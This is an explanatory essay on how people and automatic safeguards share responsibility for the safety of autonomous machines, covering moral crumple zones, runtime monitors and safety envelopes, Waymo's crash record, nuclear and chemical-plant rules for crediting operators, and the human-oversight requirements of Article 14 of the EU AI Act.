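*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator kept in an automated system can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what the technology did. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

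One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators made it worse by shutting off cooling pumps that had started automatically. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed to know, so they relied on the level in a tank, which stayed full and misled them. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error.

Elish also reads the crash of Air France Flight 447 differently from Cummings, who attributed it to the pilots. Airbus knew that the speed sensors on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules that Elish cites, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covered how the autopilot and the pilots worked together, so when the handover went wrong, only the pilots could be at fault.

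This criticism applies as much to certification as to human oversight, because a certificate that assumes a competent person will take over covers only part of the system. The remedy could be to certify the person and machine together, or to build a machine that never needs an urgent handover. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, chose the second option. According to Elish, it gave up on a car that would handle all but the hardest driving because it could not reasonably solve the handover problem.

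Uber's fatal crash in Tempe is a more recent example. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Yet the car was a modified Volvo with its own automatic braking, which was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an expectation that the Volvo's system would have stopped the car before it hit the pedestrian. People usually describe the crash as a failure of attention, but it also shows the value of a second brake that depends on neither the main software nor the driver.

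### A simple component that can overrule a complex one

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked component that can override a complex controller when the machine nears a safety limit. The standard version is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. In this design, a complex controller normally drives the machine and does not need to be verified. A simple controller can do little except bring the machine to a safe state. A switch tracks the machine's position and speed, and gives control to the simple controller while it can still make the machine safe.

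Suppose a delivery robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a kerb, and the switch checks its position ten times a second. The robot takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to brake to a stop. If the switch lets the complex controller continue, the robot may cover 0.1 metres before the next check. The switch must therefore take over whenever the kerb is less than 0.25 metres away. The robot then stops in time even if the complex controller's commands would have driven it off the edge.

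This design makes certification much easier. An assessor has to check the switch, the brakes and the sensor that measures the distance to the kerb, all of which have a written specification. The assessor can largely ignore the neural network that chose the route.

A monitor can also intervene gradually. In *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, Strawn and Sokol (2023) suggest that regulators could draw on tools such as control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a machine may use up its safety margin. For example, a rule might let the margin shrink at a rate of at most twice its current size per second. A robot with half a metre to spare could then approach an obstacle at up to 1 metre per second, but with 10 centimetres to spare it could approach at only 0.2 metres per second, and with no margin left it could not approach at all. Strawn and Sokol warn that safety around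 people and other vehicles remains a fundamental difficulty, because the robot often doesn't know what they intend to do.

Certificates also go out of date, because a system and its surroundings change after certification. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), therefore propose that a robot store a machine-readable version of its safety limits and check itself against them. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the robot can classify the sensor as faulty and stop relying on it. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong readings is harder to detect.

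### Envelopes for cars and other machines

In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, David Manheim (2018) argues that machine learning fails in ways that call for a person, but that people are so much slower than computers that waiting for them often removes the reason for using the machine. He proposes letting the machine decide freely inside an envelope, a set of limits on what it may do.

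The strongest kind of envelope comes with a proof. Manheim's example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for driverless cars that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues published in 2017. The rule for following another car assumes the worst. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be at least

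vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here, v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the reaction time. The car behind accelerates at no more than a and then brakes at no less than b, and the car in front brakes at no more than B.

If both cars travel at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and a is 2, b is 5 and B is 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 19.3 metres. It can be proved that no cars will ever collide if they all keep to the rules. But if the road is wet and the car behind can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 36 metres. A car that still uses 5 for b will follow at 19.3 metres, which satisfies the formula but is much too close.

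The circuit breaker, at the other extreme, stops a system at a fixed limit without any model of how the system works. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading after a large price movement. Circuit breakers require very little knowledge of the system and give a correspondingly weak guarantee.

Manheim proposes a dynamic safety envelope as a compromise. Software monitors for signs that conditions have changed, and people review those signs and adjust the limits at their own pace. On an icy morning, for example, a supervisor could halve the speed limit for every delivery robot in town without taking part in their individual decisions. An industry body or regulator could set the limits instead of the operating company. Manheim called the idea a stopgap and knew of no such system when he wrote. It still relies on a person in an important way, because someone has to recognise that the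 old limits no longer fit.

### The distance between a robot and a person

Factory robots already work within calculated limits. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives a formula for how far apart the robot and a person must be while the robot is moving. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes the specification's requirements.

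The formula assumes that the person walks straight towards the robot until it stops. If nobody measures the person's speed, the designer must assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The last three values below are example margins, and the real ones would depend on the equipment.

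| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot moves while reacting | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot moves while braking | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| Reach of an arm before the sensor detects it | assumed | 0.20 |
| Error in the person's measured position | assumed | 0.10 |
| Error in the robot's measured position | assumed | 0.02 |
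| **Total** | | **1.21** |

The robot must start braking when the person comes within 1.21 metres. Engineers can measure the uncertainty in this calculation. They can test the brakes a thousand times, record how far off the sensor's readings are and add a margin for the error.

The result is only as accurate as those measurements. If a person runs at 3 metres per second, the first line becomes 1.20 metres and the total becomes 1.77. A robot that waited until the runner was 1.21 metres away could still be moving at about a quarter of its original speed when they collided. If oil on the floor doubled the braking time, the required distance would be 1.84 metres even for a walking person. And if the sensor doesn't register a person crouching behind a pallet, the robot has no measured distance to compare with the required one.

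A runtime monitor has the same weakness. A laser scanner might detect an open trench that the robot's camera missed, but a tarpaulin stretched tightly over the trench would look like level ground to both. Separate sensors help when they fail for different reasons, and somebody has to anticipate those reasons.

Larger margins cover more surprises but make the robot less useful. On a pavement 2 metres wide, a robot half a metre wide can't stay 1.21 metres from an oncoming pedestrian. It would have to stop and let everyone pass, which is safe enough but would slow deliveries on a busy street.

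### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis are a way to test a whole machine in traffic. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same five urban areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
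| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The serious-injury figures imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. That gap is very large, even allowing for chance in such a small number. The result also contrasts with Cummings's view in 2019 that driverless cars were "deeply flawed" at reliably identifying objects.

The comparison needs several adjustments to be fair. Waymo must report even slight contacts to the US road safety regulator, whereas human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, so the company raises the human injury figure. It excludes freeways and weights the human crash rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which another vehicle, object or person touched one of its cars, regardless of fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space.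 Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is a 2025 study by its own researchers, covering 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written accounts of 736 incidents involving driverless or supervised cars from several companies. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, and thought this was at least possible for 22 percent. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This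 was 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

The method is subjective, but it avoids having to estimate how many crashes human drivers fail to report, and it reaches a similar conclusion. Waymo's advantage varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

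The study also found that Waymo's driverless cars don't have the high rate of rear-end collisions that Cummings's 2023 report found in self-driving cars, which was about twice the human rate. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often, but the numbers are small enough that this second difference could be due to chance. Cummings's finding may still be true of earlier test fleets.

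*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the regulator and compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage figures. It can't show whether a fleet crashes less often, but its findings agree in direction with Waymo's results by crash type.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics object that average human driving is a poor standard. Streetsblog (2026) reported the insurance institute's findings under a headline that called the human safety bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average human driver doesn't make a system "safe", because the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They still consider the comparison legitimate, since those people are on the roads too. An attentive, sober driver would be harder to beat, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

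Insurance claims data address part of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that also compared the company's cars with recent human-driven models equipped with modern driver assistance. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for injuries, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the analysis in collaboration with Waymo, which makes it less independent than the institute's study.

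Driverless cars also travel empty much of the time, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the institute's data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of those, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes with passengers in the car. Empty trips therefore make Waymo's injury figures look better, but they can't explain the reduction in airbag deployments, because the airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

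The headline numbers also come from a narrow record. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to analysts, the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The cities have little snow. No other driverless company publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate its crash rate, so Waymo's results are weak evidence about its competitors. The cars can also request advice from remote staff, so the record includes occasional human help, although no one has to watch the road for them.

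Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge. The human drivers in the institute's study were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over the study's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's record of zero is therefore almost uninformative. The company considers even its current mileage too small to show a significant difference in fatal crashes.

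The same problem appears when the record is converted into hours, the unit certifiers use. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 18 million hours, or one serious-injury crash every 6 million hours, compared with one every 310,000 hours for human drivers. This is a great improvement, but no fleet has driven close to the billion hours needed to observe the failure rates that aviation regulators demand. A certifier who wanted that level of assurance would have to get it from analysis of the design and use the crash record as a check.

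### Averages and unfamiliar events

A machine can have an excellent average safety record and still fail every time it meets a particular rare situation. Suppose that an unusual situation arises once every 50 million miles and that the car causes a serious injury each time. This would add 0.02 crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from about 0.01 to 0.03, which is still 86 percent below the human rate.

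A city that wants the fewest injuries could reasonably accept this, because the average already includes those crashes. Refusing the cars would mean accepting many more ordinary collisions to prevent a few bizarre ones. But Cummings's own test is stricter. The machine must be better than a person in similar circumstances, and there is too little data on the strangest circumstances to tell whether it is.

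The average is also a poor guide once circumstances change. A record from dry, mapped streets gives limited information about snow, and Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate. Moreover, every car in a fleet may run the same software. A thousand such cars could all drive into a flooded underpass on the same evening, whereas some of a thousand human drivers, each deciding separately, would turn back. The previous year's average would not have revealed this risk.

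In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, and dragged her underneath it. Staying still would have been safer, but a runtime monitor could have kept the car still only if an engineer had thought to make it check for a person underneath.

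## The case for rating the person as part of the safety system

In Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, no certificate covered how the autopilot and the pilots worked together. Supporters of the third position would close that gap by treating the person as a component. They would require a written specification of what the person must do, how quickly and with what information, and an estimate of how often the person will fail. They would give the person no more credit in the safety case than the specification and estimate support.

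In most jobs, people probably contribute something to safety but can't always be relied on to cope with uncertain decisions. A company that keeps people in charge of such decisions often just assumes that they will cope, while a company that certifies the machine alone plans as if they will contribute nothing. For decades, chemical plants and nuclear power stations have had to decide how far to rely on people.

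### What an operator is worth in a chemical plant

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates sites that handle dangerous substances. According to HSE's *Control systems*, an operator who has to act for a safety function to work is part of the safety-related system. By HSE's figures, the operator of a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action once in ten demands. A site that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, may be able to claim one failure in 100, but nothing better. A typical operator therefore only just reaches SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

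In the town with the delivery robots, injuries had to fall by a factor of 2,000, from about one a year for each robot. An operator who responds to alarms and fails one time in ten would cut that to one every ten years. The automatic stop must then provide the remaining factor of 200, which means failing no more than once in 200 demands. With the operator, the stop therefore needs to meet only SIL 2 instead of the SIL 3 it needed alone, provided that the operator and the stop don't tend to fail together.

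HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, classes an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten as a "low integrity" function. A site can claim more than that, but the sensor, the alarm, the operator and whatever the operator controls then count together as a safety instrumented system, and the site should follow BS EN 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems. The threshold is ten because, as HSE explains elsewhere, that standard in practice doesn't apply to anything below SIL 1.

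To earn the credit under HSE's advice for safety-related alarms, a site must give each alarm a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and train the operator in it. The alarm must stay in view while it is active, and it should be independent of the process control system. The site should also state the workload and performance it expects of the operator, and verify both.

Even then, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) doubts that a designer could confidently assume only one failure in 100 alarms. It argues that engineers can estimate human performance but not calculate it, because they can't accurately measure everything that affects an operator at work. The same caution applies to the figure of one in ten, which is a convention that regulators consider prudent. A remote operator with six robots and a poor video link could easily do worse.

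### The first half hour of a nuclear fault

Nuclear regulators limit the credit given to human action according to the time available. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) is a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). If a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes, ONR expects the safety systems to start automatically and work without human help. The 30 minutes run from when the operators receive an indication that the plant needs protection.

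ONR set the figure on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are stressed and face many alarms without yet knowing what has happened. The rule makes designers build in enough capacity, such as a large enough tank of cooling water, to carry the plant through that period. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators need.

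Suppose a control-room crew would take 12 minutes to notice a fault, diagnose it and plan a response, and another 5 minutes to start a pump. They would probably finish in 17 minutes, but the safety analysis assumes that they begin work on the pump at minute 30 and finish at minute 35. If the plant needs the pump by minute 40, the design passes with 5 minutes to spare. If it needs the pump by minute 20, the designer should normally automate the pump, even though the crew would probably be fast enough.

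The crew may still act during the half hour. They can start a safety system early or try to revive one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. A rating for a person should therefore include the harm the person might cause, which a count of missed alarms leaves out.

ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver might get credit for reacting to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load, few things can go wrong, and the right action is always to stop. The rule also covers only the faults that a plant's designers must plan for. When analysts calculate the overall probability of an accident, they instead use their best estimate of how long the crew would take. ONR has put out for consultation a new edition of the principles behind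 the rule, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

American practice has been less strict. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set time criteria that an operator's action had to meet before a reactor's safety analysis could count it. But an industry white paper that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff commented on (NRC, 2008) listed several approved actions that operators had less than 15 minutes to perform, such as manually shutting down the reactor in some emergencies. The industry also proposed assuming that operators need very little time for diagnosis if at least two separate alarms sound. The NRC's staff replied that this seemed unrealistic, because a computer failure during an accident would set off a cascade of alarms.

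A car on a motorway cannot give its driver half an hour to respond. If road regulators adopted the nuclear reasoning, they would give no credit for an urgent takeover, and the car would have to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A delivery robot that has already stopped at a trench can wait while an operator studies the picture, so a nuclear inspector would find remote assistance to a stationary machine the easiest kind of human help to accept.

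### Four conditions for effective oversight

An overseer needs more than time. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight by how well it reduces risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | How a robot's remote operator could lack it |
|---|---|---|
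| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference | The stop command doesn't reach the robot |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and the options | The trench is outside the camera's view |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | Hours without an incident have sent the operator's mind wandering |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | A bonus for fast deliveries discourages the operator from stopping robots |

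Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, and they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This makes Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone precise. If an operator had no working stop command or no view of the trench, the company had no effective overseer and cannot fairly hold the operator responsible.

People in that position seem to sense it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

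The four conditions can conflict. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but an operator who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to the design of the overseer's job and recommends stimulating tasks and real autonomy to sustain attention. That advice is hard to combine with HSE's preference for a response that never varies.

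Sterz and colleagues examine how well Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, fits their conditions for effectiveness. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough for a given job. A rating can supply the missing number. Suppose the robot's stop command fails to arrive 1 percent of the time, the picture misleads the operator 5 percent of the time, and the operator is distracted 4 percent of the time. If these problems are unrelated and the operator always means well, everything works in 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.96 of cases, or about 90 percent. Together, these three fairly small weaknesses produce about one failure in ten, which is HSE's typical figure for an operator.

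### Stopping, choosing and taking part

An assessor also has to know what kind of task to rate. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts overseers' tasks using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that sometimes passes a question to an outside source, in this case the person, and continues with the answer. A question counts as real only if the person's answer can change which results are possible, and halting the program doesn't count as a result.

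If the program asks no real questions, the person can only let it continue or stop it, which Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. If it asks one real question at the end and adopts the answer as its output, the setup is an endpoint action. If it asks more than one, with no limit fixed in advance, the setup is an involved interaction. At the trench, a robot under trivial monitoring might show its operator a single detour to accept or reject. In an endpoint action, it might show several detours and let the operator pick one. In an involved interaction, it might ask whether the planks look firm, plan again, ask whether the road is quiet, and continue this way until they settle on a route.

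These categories do not correspond to the distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. An operator who must approve every detour is in the loop, but is still a trivial monitor if they can only answer yes or no.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, in which a program can keep consulting a person. Mathematically, such a program can solve more problems than one that consults the same person only once. Repeated consultation is also more practical, because a person can answer twenty fixed yes-or-no questions but could not read through the equivalent list of 2²⁰ (about a million) routes to choose one. Each question reveals something about what the program is doing. But after an accident, investigators find it harder to work out which of the many human and machine decisions caused it. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off between explanation and responsibility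 unavoidable.

Their argument concerns what a person and a machine could achieve together, since the formal model doesn't assume that the person's answers are correct. For rating the person, the order of preference is nearly the reverse of theirs. A person who can only press "stop" has one action to learn, and an assessor can test it repeatedly. An open-ended exchange can go wrong in a different way each time, so testing one conversation provides little evidence about the next. A company could let its operators both talk with the machine and stop it, but claim safety credit only for the stop.

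Chiodo and colleagues also divide the failures of such setups into five classes. They developed the classes from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, then compared them with the research literature. Their main worked example is Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. They treat the safety driver's role as trivial monitoring, although the driver could also take the wheel.

| Class of failure | Examples | In the Uber crash |
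|---|---|---|
| Machine | Unexpected inputs, wrong outputs | The software had no category for a jaywalker and misclassified the pedestrian for 4.1 seconds |
| Process and workflow | Late warnings, unrealistic expectations | The driver got a first warning 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Human–machine interface | Confusing displays, poor training | The setup let the driver watch a video |
| Person | Fatigue, automation bias, unfitting intentions | The driver was looking down from 6 seconds before impact |
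| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or social expectations | Liability fell on the driver rather than the company |

Uber expected the driver to keep both hands hovering above the wheel, because touching it would switch off the self-driving mode. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes before the crash. Few people could do that job well. Only one of the table's five rows concerns the driver's conduct.

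The type of task affects which failures are likely. Chiodo and colleagues expect trivial monitors to suffer most from fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to stop the machine. An endpoint action depends heavily on one clear display. A long exchange can wear the person down, or look like careful oversight when the answers barely affect the result. These expectations are reasonable and help an assessor decide what to measure, but Chiodo and colleagues give no failure rates for the task types.

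### Warning a driver early enough

Uber's warning came far too late to be useful. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) shows how to build a controller that provably warns its driver in time. An engineer first writes a specification of what the car must always do and what the surrounding traffic may do. A program then treats driving as a game between the car and the traffic. If the car can always win, the program produces a fully autonomous controller. If the traffic can force the car to break a rule, no controller can guarantee the specification, so the car will occasionally need a driver.

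Li and colleagues set four requirements for the controller in that case. It must use only what it has observed so far, not predictions, to decide whether to call the driver. It must call no more often than necessary. It must call at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the driver's response time. And it must drive correctly until the call and for T − 1 steps afterwards.

The paper cites driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. If the controller takes ten steps a second, a slow driver needs 25 steps of warning (T = 25), during which a car moving at 15 metres per second covers 37.5 metres. Uber's warning was equivalent to T = 2, or 0.2 seconds.

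The requirement to call rarely conflicts with the requirement to call early, so the program assigns a cost to each possible warning point. In most cases, the cost is

penalty × steps to the nearest failure ÷ number of moves open to the traffic

Suppose the base penalty is 0.1 and the traffic has four possible moves. A warning six steps before a failure has a penalty of 0.1 × 6 ÷ 4 = 0.15, and one three steps before it has a penalty of 0.075. Earlier warnings have higher penalties because the driver spends longer in control, and because the traffic may never make all the moves that lead to a failure. The program then finds the set of warning points that blocks every path to a failure with the lowest total penalty, excluding any points fewer than T steps from a failure.

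In the test case, a car has to keep another car in sight while a third car can pull in between them. With T = 1, the program found three combinations of moves by the other two cars that should trigger a warning. If none of them occurs, the first car can follow the second by itself without breaking the specification.

Li and colleagues prove that their method always produces either a fully autonomous controller or one that meets all four requirements, as long as the car starts at least T steps from any failure. This is a strong result about the warning, but the proof puts no limits on what the driver does after taking over, so it holds even if the driver is asleep. The specification must also list what the traffic can do, so a move the engineer left out could cause a failure without any warning. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) adds that calling a person is an option only in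 some settings.

### After the handover

Later researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to the person. Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta (2025), in *Synthesizing Operationally Safe Controllers*, model the user's decisions and body together with the controller, and apply the method to car braking and automated insulin delivery. They prove that the system stays safe with at least a stated probability if the user's actions stay within a range the model defines. When a diabetic eats an unplanned meal, the guarantee depends on how well the model represents unplanned meals.

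*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a controller that first gives the driver a hint, then brakes by itself if the danger grows. Li and colleagues, by contrast, considered letting a controller override the driver unsafe because engineers can't fully model the surroundings. The nuclear rule suggests a compromise, in which the machine may add a simple protective action, but neither the machine nor the person can cancel a protective action that is working.

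Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that analysts of a new aircraft must describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. Manufacturers have their own ways of checking these expectations, but the aviation industry has no well-established common practice. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two standards committees to work on the problem. Carmakers make a related judgement under ISO 26262 when they grade how easily a driver could control a failure.

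Engineers can at least describe the person's role formally. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis describes a project that modelled a pilot and an autonomous co-pilot together and analysed what happens when the pilot responds late. Such work is far from routine. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 demonstration projects on the safety of autonomous systems and found that only one, for an ambulance service, had applied a method for understanding the wider work around the machine.

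The best argument against relying on ratings is that pilots can prevent accidents even when they have no procedure to rehearse. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent of the incidents, and more than 45 percent of those malfunctions had no checklist or defined procedure. HSE gives credit for a simple response that never varies, which leaves out rescues that pilots have to improvise.

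The study covers only successes, so it can't show how often pilots fail without a checklist. An airline would therefore be unwise to lower its risk estimate by assuming some number of future rescues. But having few rated tasks is not a good reason to remove the pilot, who can still improvise even if the safety case leaves improvisation out of the risk calculation.

### When the person and the machine fail together

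Suppose a machine makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 demands, and its supervisor misses one failure in ten. If the two fail independently, both fail in 1/10,000 × 1/10 of demands, or 1 in 100,000. But the 1/10 has to be the supervisor's miss rate in the cases the machine gets wrong. If the supervisor misses half of those, both fail in 1 in 20,000 demands.

| Share of the machine's mistakes that the person misses | Both fail | Risk reduction from the person |
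|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 500,000 | 50 times |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 times |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | None |

An ordinary test of the supervisor won't show which row applies. Out of a million hazards, suppose the machine misjudges 100 and the supervisor, working alone, would miss 100,000. If their errors are unrelated, the supervisor would miss about 10 of the 100 hazards that the machine misjudges. If both struggle with fog and glare, the supervisor might miss 50 of them. The supervisor's overall miss rate is 10 percent in both cases. To measure the overlap, an assessor needs the machine's own mistakes, and a million hazards produce only 100 of them.

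An operator who sees the street through the robot's camera shares the camera's blind spots, so the operator's failures are likely to overlap with the robot's. HSE's advice to keep safety alarms separate from the control system addresses this problem in chemical plants. Similarly, under the white paper that the NRC staff reviewed, if a computer fault disables the automatic protection, operators count as a backup only if the fault leaves their displays and controls unaffected or they have adequate alternatives.

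The machine's output can also influence the person. Sterz and colleagues describe how a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant pays more attention to information that supports the score. They add that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable machine, because it is then rational for people to focus on other tasks. Improving the machine can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching its mistakes. If a manufacturer cuts the machine's error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the supervisor goes from missing one mistake in ten to missing half, the combined failure rate only falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

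When the robot is confidently wrong, as it is about the tarpaulin, the last row of the table applies to any operator who waits for an alarm.

The overlap can be small if people and machines find different things difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* found such a difference across types of test question. Designers could also reduce the overlap by giving the operator a separate camera or, in a suggestion Sterz and colleagues discuss, by showing the machine's answer only after the person has reached one. There is time for this second approach when a robot is waiting at a trench, but not when a car is moving at speed.

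For the town with the delivery robots, how reliable the automatic stop must be depends on how many of its failures the operator catches. If the operator catches nine out of ten, the stop may fail up to once in 200 demands, but if the operator catches only half, the limit is once in 1,000.

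## What laws and standards require

A regulator could just require the town to have an operator, or could also make it measure how many of the automatic stop's failures the operator catches. Existing laws and standards differ on whether a person must be present, what that person must be able to do and what the company must prove. Most set much firmer requirements for the machine than for the person, and some restrict what the person may do.

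### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and policing, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. The European Commission publishes the official text online.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and "in particular" those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore needed largely for cases that the other safeguards missed, and an overseer's average performance is a poor guide to how well they will handle those cases.

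Paragraph 3 requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column below applies the list to a radiologist whose software looks for strokes in brain scans.

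| Point | The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies | Know that the developer tested it on few children's scans |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a "clear" result invites a quick look |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "80" is a probability or just a score |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Report a stroke that the software missed |
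| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switch it off and send all scans to the ordinary queue |

Point (b) is weaker than it looks, because a radiologist can be aware of automation bias and still be subject to it. Point (e) assumes that a safe state exists, which is easy to arrange for a queue of scans but much harder for a machine halfway through an operation.

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If both people look at the same blurred photograph, they will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second check adds less than it seems to. The second check is not required for policing, migration, border control or asylum where national or EU law treats it as disproportionate.

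The only figure in the article is the number two, and it does not specify how many of the system's errors an overseer must catch, how quickly, or how to measure this. The next article of the Act requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but no provision requires the same for the overseer. According to the German engineering association VDE, the deployer must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. These duties are sensible, but a hospital could meet all of them and still have radiologists who miss half of the software's mistakes. The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 would give a regulator grounds to object, but only after someone had measured how many mistakes the radiologists missed.

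### The dates, and the machines left outside

None of these requirements apply yet, because the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. That is a delay of 16 months for the first group and a year for the second.

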